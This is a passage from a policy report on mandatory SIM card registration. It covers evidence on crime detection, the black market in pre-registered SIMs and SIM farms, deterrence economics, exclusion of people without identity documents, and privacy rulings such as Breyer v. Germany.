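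Tanzanian officials promised similar benefits. President John Magufuli said in December 2019 that registration would help fight mobile phone fraud, and a spokesman for the regulator argued that "no one can forge fingerprints." ENACT's *Will mandatory SIM card registration rid Tanzania of cybercrime?* (2020) found that the regulator was struggling to enforce the law even after a fairly successful registration drive. The law did not provide for the prompt removal of dead subscribers, for example, so criminals could keep using their details. In neighboring Kenya, prisoners were still defrauding people with unregistered or irregularly registered SIMs five years after registration became mandatory.

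People in Kenya and Tanzania nevertheless overwhelmingly supported registration in interviews for *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023), often because they felt safer. One hoped that a victim of SIM swapping, in which a thief takes over somebody's phone number, could now learn the thief's name. The interviews show that people value the prospect of identifying criminals, but they don't measure how often police can do so. Five Tanzanian participants and one Kenyan also worried that registration would push people to use SIMs in someone else's name.

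### When a subscriber's name helps police

The best argument for registration is probably that it helps police solve crimes, whether or not it deters them. Biometric Update's *Pakistan government verifies 53 million SIMs via biometric system* includes the claim that a SIM is "not a primary source of crime but a useful tool for investigation."

Criminals do use prepaid phones. In a Swiss parliamentary debate in 2003, Doris Leuthard said that prepaid phones figured in 60 to 70 percent of interception operations and in nearly all organized crime cases. But these figures don't show how much a register would help, since the police were already intercepting those phones without one.

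South African court cases provide some evidence. The country's registration law, known as RICA, came into force in July 2009, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Mandatory Registration of SIM Cards*. Swart searched court archives for *Missed Call* and found that RICA records help when they are accurate, but she found no public statistics on how many convictions they had contributed to.

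One of Swart's sources, a mobile security specialist, estimated that for every case in which RICA information worked, there were ten in which it was false and call data caught the offender. This is one person's impression, and surprising cases are easier to remember. But he gave an example of how call data can replace a name. An investigator looking for a fraudster had a phone number with false registration details. Call records showed that the suspect regularly phoned a pizzeria. The staff there recognized the number and gave a name and description, and police waited at the pizzeria and arrested him.

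A false record can also waste time. Swart describes a thief who used a woman's credit card to buy R28,500 of prepaid phone vouchers. The register listed the thief's number under the name of an 86-year-old man in Hillbrow, Johannesburg. Neither the phone company's employee nor the policeman on the case believed the man existed, and nobody found the thief.

Krishnakumar considers when a name from the register is useful in four hypothetical investigations: a lost phone, a bomb plot, an attack at several sites, and a lone attacker or independent cell. Its usefulness depends on what else the police have, which may include call records, past or live location data, and the handset number (IMEI). The IMEI identifies the phone itself and normally stays the same when the user changes SIMs.

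Suppose police find a phone near the scene of a burglary. If the burglar registered the SIM under his real name, the register could give them that name within hours. Without a register, they could check where the phone was at night and which numbers were called from it most often, which would take longer but might well identify the same person. Either way, they would have to show that he dropped the phone during the burglary and not while walking past the day before.

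In a bomb plot, speed matters more. If police hear a known suspect tell someone at an unfamiliar number that the attack is tomorrow, a correct name and address for that number could save lives, but a false one could send armed officers to the wrong house. Live location data would be more useful than a name if the person he called is carrying the phone, because police need to find him before they need to know who he is. But if he has switched it off, an accurate register entry might be their best lead.

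People planning an attack at several sites may buy new phones and use them only to call each other. Careful attackers would not register these in their own names. Call records could still reveal the group, because it is unusual for a handful of new numbers to contact only one another. If one attacker had previously used his handset with a personal SIM, the handset's identification number would link the two SIMs. The register could then supply the name attached to the older SIM, which he may have registered in his own name before he had a reason to hide it.

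A lone attacker may never discuss his plans by phone, in which case police would have no suspicious number to look up before the attack. Afterwards, they may already have him in custody, so finding his name on a SIM registration would add little. Registration might help more if he escaped and left a phone behind.

A registered name is therefore most useful when the offender was careless or acted on impulse, when police need an answer quickly, and when the phone has too little history for call records to help. It is least useful against people who plan ahead. The GSMA similarly argues that the most serious criminals and terrorists are likely to be the best at evading registration.

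Registration can also make call records more useful, even when an offender has registered under a false name. He still phones relatives, friends and shops, most of whom have no reason to hide their identities, so detectives can use the register to identify them from his call history and visit them. In the South African case the number belonged to a pizzeria, which police could have found in a phone book, but a cousin's prepaid number would have been much harder to trace without a register.

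## How do offenders get phone numbers that are registered to someone else?

Offenders usually buy these numbers. Police and regulators mostly describe SIMs that a dealer or sales agent has already registered in another person's name, which can sell for less than 20 US cents in the Philippines and Nigeria. Offenders also get other people to register SIMs for them, register with stolen or invented identities, or use foreign numbers and internet services that the local law doesn't cover.

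Police can use a register to find an offender only if the person who registered the SIM is also its user, the identity document is genuine, the agent checks it properly, and the offender uses a channel that the law covers. Every method of evading registration causes at least one of these conditions to fail.

### Buying a SIM in a stranger's name

In August 2026, Philippine police arrested a 26-year-old man in Bulacan province on suspicion of selling registered SIMs online for 10 pesos each, and seized 400 cards. Daily Tribune's *Man nabbed for selling registered SIM cards at P10 each* (2026) reports that, according to police, he admitted registering some of them with other people's identities because registered cards were easier to sell. He had bought others already registered by someone else. Mandatory registration helped create this market because unregistered SIMs no longer work, so buyers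 who want to stay anonymous need SIMs registered to another person.

Philippine customers register SIM cards online. They enter their details and upload photographs of both sides of an identity card, but they do not have to appear in person or take a face test, as SunStar's *Facial verification for SIM registration sought* explains. The phone company therefore cannot tell the identity card's owner from someone who stole it.

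A face-to-face check does not help if the agent is dishonest. Tanzanian agents must compare a customer's fingerprint with the national identity database, so in theory nobody can register without being there. But four of the Tanzanians interviewed for *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* had bought pre-registered SIMs from agents. According to other customers, agents used one customer's fingerprint to register several SIMs and kept the extras to sell. One parent who had registered a single SIM for a child later learned that there were five registrations.

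HumanIPO's *NCC nabs three telecoms agents for pre registering SIM cards* describes a sting in Nigeria in which officials caught three agents using the official registration machines to register SIMs repeatedly with the same thumbprints. A search for duplicate prints should have exposed this without a sting.

In these cases the register holds a complete record of a real person, or at least of a real fingerprint, but the record is useless for finding the SIM's user. Invented identities are cheap too. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay found agents who charged 1,000 naira to forge a registration, and roadside vendors who sold pre-registered or recycled SIMs for as little as 200 naira. Reporters and police gathered these prices case by case, not systematically, but such low prices suggest that supply is plentiful.

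### Borrowing a name

A straw registrant registers a SIM for someone else to use. In the interview study, 28 Kenyans used, or had once used, a SIM in another person's name. Sixteen of them had registered it under a relative's identity, usually because they had no identity card of their own. One paid the owner of the card 200 shillings (about $1.47).

The document here is genuine and the agent may have checked it carefully, but the SIM's user is not the person it is registered to, and that person may face the consequences of what the user does. One Kenyan took out small loans on a SIM registered to someone else because a default would damage that person's credit record instead of his own. A Tanzanian said a friend ended up at the police station after somebody used a SIM registered in the friend's name, apparently for fraud.

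### Why agents cooperate

Agents who earn a commission or retail margin on each SIM lose money when they turn a customer away, and they gain nothing from checking carefully. Competition gives them even less reason to refuse a sale. In ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria's SIM card sellers determined to trade*, one Nigerian seller said that about twenty SIM sellers worked in the same park, and he doubted that any of them would stop selling because of an order from the capital.

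The agent also runs little risk. A false registration looks the same as a genuine one in the operator's files. It is discovered only if police look up the number or if the person named in the record happens to check, and by then it may be hard to tell who entered the details. Operators could look for agents who register unusually large numbers of SIMs, but they earn money from every active line, which may weaken their incentive to do so.

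Street arrests often miss the person who made the false record. When Nigerian officials found a woman selling pre-registered SIMs in a Lagos market, their head of enforcement, Salisu Abdu, said he was sure she was not registering them herself. Somebody with access to a registration machine had supplied her.

### Nigeria's fine on MTN

If agents have no reason to be careful, a government can penalize the operators who appoint them. Nigeria tried this in 2015, when its telecoms regulator, the Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC), fined the four main operators 120.4 million naira because pre-registered lines were active on their networks, according to ITWeb Africa's *MTN Nigeria hit with record high NGN1 trillion fine*. A month later, the NCC fined one of them, the South African group MTN, about 1.04 trillion naira, or $5.2 billion. The fine was 200,000 naira for each of 5.1 million unregistered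 subscribers, according to MTN's statement to shareholders, published by the news site TechCentral.

The much larger of the two fines was for unregistered lines, which MTN had disconnected in August and September 2015, after the deadline. A regulator can count such lines from the operator's own files. The smaller fine was for pre-registered lines, whose records look complete until someone discovers that they are false. Penalties like these give an operator a much stronger reason to make sure that every line has a record than to make sure that the record is true.

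MTN's chief executive, Sifiso Dabengwa, resigned over the fine that November (DW, *Nigerian executive steps down over fine*, 2015). The authorities reduced the fine to $3.4 billion and then raised it to $3.9 billion, and in June 2016 MTN settled for 330 billion naira, about $1.7 billion (Tredger, *MTN Nigeria settles fine*, 2016). The company had three years to pay and agreed to list its Nigerian business on the local stock exchange, TechCentral reported. The settlement was roughly 65,000 naira per line, a third of the original charge.

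The NCC also went after the agents. From February 2017 it required operators to register SIMs only in controlled premises, with a fine of 5 million naira a day for violations, according to BusinessDay. By April 2019 a special task force had arrested more than 200 suspects, many of whom were still on trial, an NCC source told BusinessDay. (Another article in BusinessDay describes more than 200 convictions, so it is not clear how many cases ended in one.)

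TODAY.NG's *NCC swoops on pre-registered SIM card dealers in Lagos* describes three days of raids by Abdu's team, in a campaign he thought was working. The team managed to buy only one pre-registered SIM at Computer Village, the city's best-known phone market, but they bought another from an operator's agent at a second market and found a trader with a large stock at a third. A few test purchases cannot establish a trend, especially once sellers hear about a raid.

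BusinessDay later found that the trade was still thriving across the country despite the penalties. In September 2026 the police cybercrime center displayed 50 pre-registered SIMs recovered from suspects. *Pre-registered SIM Cards Pose Threat to National Security, Police Assert* (Aleke, 2026) reports that the center's director, Akaninyene Ezima, blamed vendors working for the phone companies and asked the companies to choose vendors more carefully, but said the police would not take the companies to court.

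The MTN fine did not end the trade in pre-registered SIMs. It may have reduced the trade, but nobody seems to have counted these SIMs consistently before and after 2015.

### SIM farms and numbers from elsewhere

Some offenders never need to hold a SIM. When someone opens an account on a social network or a messaging app, the platform usually texts a one-time code to their phone number. A SIM farm is a business that runs SIMs in bulk, in racks of devices called SIM boxes, and sells the codes those SIMs receive to people who want fake accounts.

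In October 2025 police in Austria, Estonia and Latvia broke up a large network that rented phone numbers to other criminals, with support from Europol and Eurojust, the EU agencies for police and judicial cooperation. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests, searches at 26 places, and the seizure of 1,200 SIM boxes, 40,000 SIM cards and five servers. The criminals who rented the numbers used them to pose as buyers of second-hand goods, as police officers, or as a son or daughter who had lost a phone and urgently needed money. The network had set up close to 50 million fake accounts.

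That is 1,250 accounts for every SIM that police seized, though the network had probably used and discarded many others. There were far fewer known victims, about 1,700 in Austria and 1,500 in Latvia. They lost around €4.5 million and €420,000 respectively (The Hacker News, *Europol dismantles SIM farm network*, 2025), or about €2,600 per victim in Austria and €280 in Latvia.

The network offered numbers registered to people from more than 80 countries. Even a perfect Austrian register would not have covered most of these numbers, so an Austrian detective who looked one up would often have needed help from a foreign government. The detective would then have received the name of someone who had nothing to do with the fraud.

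Foreign SIMs also create a gap in registration when their users travel, because the local network only checks with the home operator that a roaming phone's subscription is valid. Mexican senators raised this problem when they repealed RENAUT, but it is unclear how often offenders use foreign SIMs, and none of the prosecutions described here depended on their use.

Internet calling is a bigger loophole. Apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram normally require a phone number to open an account, but the number can come from any country, and the person who receives the verification code does not have to be the one who uses the account. Marvin Tort, a columnist for the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, is therefore partly right to argue that these apps, along with virtual phone numbers, let people avoid SIM registration entirely.

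Some websites publish the text messages that arrive at shared, disposable numbers, so anyone can read a verification code there. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of these sites, found that people mostly used them to get around account checks without a personal number. Messages connected with fake accounts had risen from thousands a year in the previous measurement, from 2018, to millions. A SIM registration law does not address this unless it also covers the companies that provide the numbers.

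### When would registration deter an offender?

Registration deters an offender only if the added cost and risk of getting a SIM outweigh the profit he could otherwise make from it before the operator blocks it.

Suppose a scammer earns $4 a day from a phone number and the operator blocks it after ten days, so each SIM brings in $40. An ordinary SIM costs $1. After registration becomes mandatory, he pays an extra $2 for a pre-registered one. Suppose also police use the register to catch one offender for every 1,000 SIMs, and being caught is as bad for him as losing $10,000. The risk of being caught is then equivalent to losing $10 per SIM.

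| Situation | Earnings before the block | Price of SIM | Cost of risk | Profit per SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registration | $40 | $1 | $0 | $39 |
| Registration | $40 | $3 | $10 | $27 |
| Registration, with ten times the black-market premium | $40 | $21 | $10 | $9 |
| Registration, with a block after three days | $12 | $3 | $10 | −$1 |
| Registration, with one arrest per 250 SIMs | $40 | $3 | $40 | −$3 |

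In this example, ordinary registration cuts the scammer's profit by almost a third, but he continues scamming. Even a tenfold rise in the black-market premium does not stop him. Blocking his number within three days stops him, as does a fourfold increase in the chance of arrest.

But the example overstates the effect of registration, because a record in a stranger's name will rarely lead police to the scammer. If we set the cost of risk to zero, he makes a $9 profit even when the operator blocks the number after three days. To make him lose money, the operator would have to block it within 18 hours, before he earns back the $3 he paid for it.

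Operators can block pre-registered SIMs quickly. In Kenya and Tanzania, they regularly ask users to confirm the identity behind their SIM, and people with pre-registered SIMs often fail. One Tanzanian woman in the interview study had registered SIMs five times. Some stopped working the same day, and the longest-lasting one worked for two months. Two months would be plenty of time for a scammer earning the amounts in the table. The checks also hurt people like this woman, who were not accused of any crime but had no SIM in their own name.

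SIM farms are harder to deter because they spread the cost of each SIM over many accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on the cost of creating fake identities, gives a formula for the cost per account. If a SIM costs K and supports m accounts, and each account has a further cost c, then each account costs K/m + c when the SIM is fully used.

If an offender buys the expensive $21 SIM from the table and each account costs another 10 cents to set up, a single account costs $21.10, but a hundred accounts opened with that SIM cost 31 cents each. If a stricter law doubles the price of the SIM to $42, the offender with a hundred accounts pays only 52 cents for each, while an honest customer who needs a single phone line pays the whole extra $21.

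Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues calculate that assuming one SIM per account overestimates the cost of fake accounts by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also show that a low enough limit on accounts per number would remove the savings from reusing a SIM without raising the price for someone with one account. However, online platforms set this limit, and each platform sees only its own accounts. One SIM can serve hundreds of platforms, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

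### Tighter checks and lower caps

Governments have responded to the black market mainly by requiring biometric checks as well as documents, and by limiting how many SIMs each person can hold.

Pakistan was early to re-verify SIM owners by fingerprint. Its 2015 campaign covered more than 100 million people and had a deadline of April 13, as *SIM verification policy will do little to curb terrorism* (The Express Tribune, 2015) reported. *PNG finalizes rules linking SIM cards to SevisPass digital ID* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that Pakistan now plans to add iris scans, and also mentions face checks in Egypt. Iris scans may be harder to fake than fingerprints, but they don't stop an agent from registering extra SIMs while an honest customer is present, as agents did in Tanzania, or a straw registrant from signing up on someone else's behalf.

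Caps on SIMs per person make the black market use up identities faster. If a stolen identity costs a dealer $10, it adds $1 to the cost of each SIM when he can register ten with it, and $2 when he can register only five. Philippine police want a limit of five SIMs per person, according to Daily Tribune's *PNP-ACG seeks 5-SIM limit, National ID requirement* (2026). With that limit, the 400 cards from the Bulacan arrest would have required at least 80 identities. This would be a nuisance for a small dealer, but perhaps not for one with a database of leaked documents.

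A cap on lines per person has to apply across operators, or a dealer who reaches it at one company can start again at the next. India allows each person nine lines in total, or six in Jammu and Kashmir, Assam and the North-East. *New SIM rules come into effect that blocks excess mobile connections* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the government ordered operators to stop giving new lines to anyone at the limit. At first, operators may check after activating a line, but they must immediately suspend any line that exceeds the limit. They have until November 30, 2026, to start checking in real time, which would prevent the excess line from working at all. The government also gives operators images of people who have reached the limit, which might help them recognize someone who applies again under another name.

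Indonesia's limit is three numbers per operator, so a person can hold more by using several operators. Its Regulation 7 of 2026 also requires biometrics alongside the national identity number, and customers who registered manually must re-register, according to Biometric Update's *Indonesia mandates biometric SIM registration*. Operators must let people see which numbers are registered under their identity and ask for the false ones to be blocked. This is one of the few measures aimed at SIMs that an agent has registered without the customer's knowledge, though it has the same weakness as the similar provision in Mexico's PANAUT.

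The Philippines has not yet decided what to do. Besides the cap, the police want biometric checks, the national identity card as the main document, and a ban on transferring a registered SIM without paperwork. The telecoms regulator has proposed registration in person. *DICT mulls fewer valid IDs for SIM registration* (Sampang, 2026) reports that the technology ministry is considering a shorter list of acceptable documents, to make false identities harder to use. Tort objects that in-person registration is slow and expensive for people in remote areas, and more open to bribery than an online form. The conduct of agents in Nigeria and Tanzania lends some support to his point about bribery. An in-person rule would make it harder to register hundreds of SIMs from a laptop, but it would also give agents more power.

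### Did the stricter rules shrink the trade?

There is little direct evidence on whether stricter checks reduce the supply of pre-registered SIMs. India's and Indonesia's rules are too new to judge, and arrests are a poor measure because they can rise when the trade grows or when police look harder. The price of a pre-registered SIM would be a better measure, since it should rise if supply falls and demand stays the same.

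The best price data are for one-time codes, not whole SIMs. A Cambridge team tracks what vendors charge for these codes in 197 countries. Its analysis, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), reports that in the year to July 2025 the average code cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The paper attributes the high prices to photo-ID rules and the cost of SIMs. This suggests that strict rules can make fake accounts more expensive, but the comparison does not separate the two causes, so we cannot say how much of the difference a registration law would produce elsewhere.

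A buyer can often avoid the higher price by choosing a number from another country. Most people who read a Facebook account's posts about American politics will never know it was opened with a Russian number. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can usually see the number, so a foreign one may expose the offender. In the month before national elections, prices for local codes rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram. The team found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. Strict national rules may therefore do more against scams that need a local number than against fake accounts in general.

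After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling codes for Russian numbers in September 2025, the University of Cambridge reports. But vendors based in Russia kept selling codes for numbers from other countries.

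## Who loses phone service when registration is compulsory?

People who have no accepted identity document or cannot easily reach a place to register are the most likely to lose service. In a GSMA survey of seven countries, women, people with disabilities and people without work were less likely than others to have a SIM in their own name. Many of them still use a phone with a SIM registered in a relative's name, so counts of deactivated SIMs are a poor measure of how many people lost service.

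### How people get cut off

The most basic obstacle to registration is not having a formal identity document. In 2013 the GSMA gave the example of Afghanistan, where the rules required one and many people did not have it.

Even people who have identity papers often have to present them in person. In 2023, Uganda ordered owners of badly registered SIMs to correct their records at a service center, bringing their original national identity card, according to Dispatch's *UCC sets deadline to switch off over 330,000 unverified SIM cards* (2023). The correction was free, though getting to the center could still cost money. Yongo points out that a person with a disability may travel a long way to an agent, be refused for having the wrong papers, and have to make the trip again.

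Biometric checks can also reject the right person. A fingerprint reader may not recognize someone, for example, because years of manual work have worn down their prints. If readers wrongly refused even 1 percent of 50 million customers, 500,000 people would need another way to prove who they are.

Some people miss the deadline because they never hear about it, cannot leave home, or distrust the government with their data. Others get too little time to register. On April 12, 2017, Uganda's regulator gave SIM owners about a week. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected in its publication *Uganda* that many Ugandans were still waiting for a national identity card. The government later moved the deadline to August 30.

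People who have registered can also lose service later. Pakistan's regulator warned in February 2026 that it may block SIMs registered with an identity card that has expired, according to ARY News' *Your mobile service could be cut* (2026).

### What people lose with the number

In 2017 Ugandan operators blocked incoming and outgoing calls and texts on unregistered SIMs, as well as data and deposits into mobile money accounts, which people manage by phone. ITWeb Africa's *Unregistered SIM card deactivation underway in Uganda* reports that owners could still withdraw their money and call the emergency services.

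Under the 2023 rules, the owner had 90 days to get the number back before the operator could give it to another customer, according to Trumpet News' *UCC* (2023). The operator had to preserve any mobile money balance for nine months and then transfer it to the central bank.

The phone number may be harder to replace than the money. Ugandans complained online that their bank accounts and paperwork depended on numbers the operators had switched off, and one said some people were working away from home in places without roaming (infrastructure.go.ug, *Over a Million SIM Cards Have Been Disconnected, Causing an Uproar*). If an operator reassigns a number, the previous owner's bank may text security codes to a stranger. A trader whose customers know only the old number could lose those customers.

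### Who has no SIM in their own name?

The best figures come from the survey in Yongo's 2021 study. Between September 2020 and January 2021, interviewers questioned 8,000 adults face to face: 2,000 in India and 1,000 each in Algeria, Bangladesh, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used quotas for age, sex, region and other characteristics to make each sample resemble its country's population.

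Three percent of respondents had no official identity document, and 14 percent had no national identity card. Governments choose which documents to accept, and a rule that accepted only the national card would shut out almost five times as many of these adults as one that accepted any official document. (A cloud provider that accepted only domestic company papers would create the same kind of problem for foreign customers.) The shares also vary widely between countries. In the worst case, 43 percent of adults had no national card, according to GSMA's *Uncredentialed and Underserved* (2021).

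The table shows the share of SIM users in each group who had a SIM in their own name. The gap is the difference between the two shares, divided by the higher one.

| Group | Own SIM | Compared with | Own SIM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No official ID | 36% | Official ID | 82% | 56% |
| Women | 71% | Men | 87% | 18% |
| Not working | 71% | Working | 87% | 18% |
| People with disabilities | 67% | People without disabilities | 80% | 17% |
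| Primary education only | 77% | Degree or postgraduate education | 85% | 9% |

These groups overlap, since more women than men were out of work. Yongo also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Having a national identity card raised the probability of having a SIM in one's own name by 33 percentage points. Being a woman, having a disability, not working and having only a primary education each lowered it.

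Living in the countryside made no statistically significant difference in the regression, which seems to conflict with the GSMA's concern about distant registration points. But the GSMA found in the same survey that rural residents were less likely to have an ID, so much of their disadvantage may come from lacking a document. The interviewers also skipped some remote and dangerous areas, where distance probably matters most.

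The survey cannot show how much of each gap the registration laws caused, because all seven countries had such a law. Some families consider it improper for a woman to register a SIM herself, and some women are not allowed to leave home to visit an agent, who is often a man. The table also leaves out people who do not use a SIM, including anyone the law has excluded completely.

Yongo counted the host countries that required SIM registration instead of interviewing refugees. Of the 172 countries that hosted refugees, 136 required it, including 19 of the 20 largest hosts, where 16.1 million refugees lived. These refugees all faced an identity requirement, but we do not know how many failed to meet it.

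Some people without an official ID still use mobile services. In the survey, 36 percent of SIM users with no official ID had registered a SIM in their own name, perhaps with a letter from a village chief, and many others used somebody else's. Quartz's *Mobile connectivity is impossible for the billion who lack a legal identity* reports that 941 million people without an official ID live in countries that require one for a SIM, but the survey contradicts its conclusion that they cannot use mobile services.

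### Why deactivation counts mislead

Rwanda deactivated more than 485,000 SIMs in 2013, after postponing its deadline several times. The GSMA reported this figure without saying how many SIMs the country had, so we cannot tell what share was deactivated.

New Vision's *Uganda telecom regulator disconnects 1.4 million SIM cards* reports the number of SIMs that the regulator said it had disconnected after the deadline of November 12, 2023. That was a little under 5 percent of the country's more than 30 million registered SIMs. The regulator's own data, however, put irregular SIMs at about 2 percent, while the Ugandan website that carried the users' complaints reported that a third of 46 million SIMs, or about 15 million, had stopped working.

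The operator Telecom Namibia lost a much larger share of its customers. It had deactivated 191,598 of its 442,410 active SIMs, or 43 percent, by April 1, 2024, according to The Brief's *Telecom loses over 191k subscribers after SIM disconnections* (2024).

The largest recent mass deactivation outside Mexico was probably in the Philippines. In July 2023 the technology minister, Ivan John Uy, estimated that 55 million SIMs had lost service (Manila Bulletin, *Deactivated SIMs may reach up to 55M*, 2023). Nigeria's 2022 order affected more lines but blocked only outgoing calls. At Nigeria's final deadline in September 2024, operators had linked 153 million of 219 million active customers to an identity number (Chinedu, *Nigeria disconnects unregistered SIM cards*, 2024). The remaining 66 million is the difference between those two totals, not a count of lines that operators cut off.

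Fewer than 55 million Filipinos were left without phone service when 55 million SIMs were deactivated, because some people own several SIMs and let the spare ones lapse. Uy said that people had used many of the deactivated SIMs only once or twice. Some people also register late. In the first two days after the cut-off, 579,341 customers of one operator, Globe, restored their service, according to BusinessWorld.

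The number of SIMs deactivated can be much larger than the number of people who lose service. Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator deactivates 1 million SIMs. Their owners had already thrown away 600,000, another 250,000 belong to people with a second SIM that still works, and owners reactivate 100,000 within a month. That leaves 50,000 SIMs whose owners have lost service.

The number of people affected could still be larger than 50,000. If three members of a household share each of those phones, 150,000 people have lost their connection. A deactivation count also omits people who could not register a first SIM. To measure exclusion, researchers would have to interview the same people before and after a deadline and ask whether they had a phone number they could use.

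### Did registration slow the growth of phone use?

Jentzsch found that registration slowed the growth of phone use in sub-Saharan Africa between 2000 and 2010. She measured growth in mobile penetration, the number of subscriptions relative to the population, so her finding does not depend on counts of deactivated SIMs.

Phone use can still rise when a registration law slows its growth. If a country would have gone from 30 subscriptions per 100 people to 40 without the law but reached only 37 with it, the law reduced subscriptions by 3 per 100 people. *Registration of Mobile Phone Users in Africa Depresses Growth in Mobile Telephony* (Jentzsch, 2012) gives two likely reasons for slower growth: registration costs customers extra, and some people cannot produce an identity document.

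Her result supports the claim that registration keeps people off the network, but it has limits. She measures subscriptions rather than people, so disconnecting idle SIMs would lower the figure without excluding anyone. Most of the laws date from 2006 or later, so there are only a few years of data after each one. Growth also slows once most people who want a phone have one. If governments tended to pass their laws at about that point, some of the slowdown would have happened anyway. Her fixed-effects model does not correct for this, because market saturation increases over time.

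### Why exclusion makes the records worse

People who cannot register a SIM usually still need a phone, so they ask someone who can. In Yongo's survey, 26 percent of female SIM users and 28 percent of SIM users with disabilities had no SIM in their own name and used someone else's.

A stricter document rule can therefore make a register less accurate. In the survey, about 11 percent of adults had some official document but no national identity card. If a government accepted only the card, and these people all switched to SIMs in relatives' names, the register would have the wrong name for another 11 percent of adults. A check against the state database would not catch the error.

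Borrowers also depend on the person whose name they use. In Uganda's 2023 campaign, the registered owner had to appear in person, so a woman using her brother's registration could not restore the line herself. The owner also takes a risk. Ugandan officials warned people they would be liable for crimes committed with numbers in their names, New Vision reported. The officials told people to make sure that anyone they registered a SIM for was "of sound legal standing," but did not tell them to stop registering SIMs for others.

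The United Arab Emirates made every subscriber re-register from 2012, after a rise in court cases over SIMs that people had given away. Customers had to bring a valid identity document to one of 151 sales outlets, and their registration expired when the document did.

### Accepting other documents and relaxing checks

Uganda hosts over 1.3 million refugees, more than any other African country. According to the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, a directive from Uganda's regulator lets most of them obtain SIMs legally. Digital Watch's *Proportionate regulation in Uganda* explains that the directive allowed refugees without a government-issued ID to sign up for mobile services in their own names. Refugees who can register gain access to phone service and have less reason to use a SIM registered in someone else's name.

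Another remedy is to require less proof for services that carry less risk. In Sri Lanka, the operator Dialog let customers open a basic mobile money account with the identity details it already held from SIM registration. The account had a transaction limit of 10,000 rupees, about $80, and customers had to confirm their identity with an agent to exceed it. By early 2013, 810,000 people had signed up and only 4,000 had upgraded. The basic account was evidently enough for most customers, but it did not help people who could not register a SIM.

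During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments relaxed their mobile money rules because they wanted people to avoid cash and crowded shops. Yongo counted 93 rule changes in 37 countries, including higher transaction limits and simpler identity checks. Jordan let people open mobile wallets remotely with fewer checks, and the number of customers rose from 600,000 to more than a million in 2020. Pakistan suspended fingerprint checks for opening accounts and withdrawing cash, and used a two-step login instead.

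It is hard to say how much the lighter checks increased sign-ups, because Jordan was also paying aid and salaries into mobile wallets and had removed some cash machine fees. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with regulators, banks and phone companies, some of which profit from new accounts. Before making the changes permanent, a government would need to know whether fraud had increased.

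### Does registration bring other people in?

Supporters can point out that registration gives some people their first identity record that a company will accept. During the pandemic, customers in Ghana and Senegal could use their existing SIM registration to open a basic mobile wallet. Someone with no bank account could then receive money from relatives or the government without another identity check.

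Registration was voluntary in Finland, as the GSMA prefers, and three operators offered a mobile signature that customers could use to identify themselves to banks, shops and the government. But a voluntary register includes only people who already see a reason to join. Some of the roughly 1.2 million people whom Colombia identified for its emergency payments might not have registered a SIM if registration had been voluntary.

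A mandate may also push people to get an identity document. Yongo describes Nigeria's re-registration campaign as partly an effort to enroll the whole country in its national identity system. In *National SIM verification Uganda*, Peters and de Groot acknowledge that registration is difficult for people without a national ID, but expect Uganda's checks on more than 22 million SIMs to improve digital financial services in the long term. Kevin Donovan, however, who studied registration across Africa, wrote in 2013 for IMTFI, a research institute on money and technology, that he expected registration to limit access to phones and thought its effect on financial inclusion was uncertain.

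Which effect is larger probably depends on whether people can get an ID before they need one to keep their phone service. The GSMA now advises governments to consider how many people have official documents and when any national identity cards will arrive. In 2017, Uganda threatened to disconnect people who were still waiting for their cards.

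## What happens to the identity records, and what have courts decided?

Phone companies or government agencies keep the records, often for years, and officials search them frequently. German officials consulted about 35 million entries in 2015. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the German register in 2020, mainly because it held little information about each person. In 2022, Mexico's Supreme Court struck down a register that would have held much more information.

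### What a name adds to call and location records

A mobile network records which SIMs connect to each mast and which numbers call each other, whether or not the country has a registration law. A register lets officials match a whole list of those SIMs and numbers to names at once.

Suppose 3,000 phones connect to the masts around a city square during a demonstration, and the police obtain the list. Without a register, they could get names for the contract customers but would have to identify each prepaid user separately, perhaps by studying whom that person calls. Detectives might do that for a murder suspect, but hardly for thousands of demonstrators. With a searchable register, they could match nearly every number to a name in an afternoon. They could also name everyone who called a journalist's number in the past month.

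Registration therefore makes more difference when police want to identify many people at once than when they are looking for one suspect, whom they can often find by other means. Some of the names will be wrong. If a woman goes to a demonstration with a SIM registered in her brother's name, his name will be on the police's list.

Comparitech warns that a SIM lets the authorities follow people's movements and online activity. Much of that tracking also works on an unregistered SIM, so registration isn't responsible for all of it. But some governments combine registration with surveillance. Researchers who studied six countries, including Nigeria, found that some had laws making operators store people's communications for possible use by the state, according to Biometric Update's *Concerns about SIM registration with biometrics are genuine, digital rights activists argue*.

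### Excessive searches, unlawful searches and breaches

Officials can search a register too much without breaking any law. Germany is a good example because its figures became evidence in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Breyer v. Germany* (2020). The country's telecoms regulator, the Federal Network Agency, runs an automated system that retrieves customers' details from operators' files for police, intelligence services and other authorities. Officials can search with part of a name or number, and the system can return similar entries as well as exact matches.

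They consulted 26.6 million entries this way in 2008. By 2015 the figure was 34.8 million, or about 95,000 a day, according to the people who brought the case. These figures count entries rather than suspects, since one loose search can return many entries and the same person can appear repeatedly. The figures also include contract customers, whose details operators would have held anyway. Still, many people must have come up only because their name or number resembled someone else's.

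Unlawful access is a different problem, because the person searching may have a valid login but no legitimate reason to search. For example, a police officer might look up his former partner's new number. The German system logs who made each request and the case reference, so an auditor could catch him. But he would not have to give reasons, the phone company could not see the search, and nobody would have to tell his former partner. The agency must also erase the log after a year.

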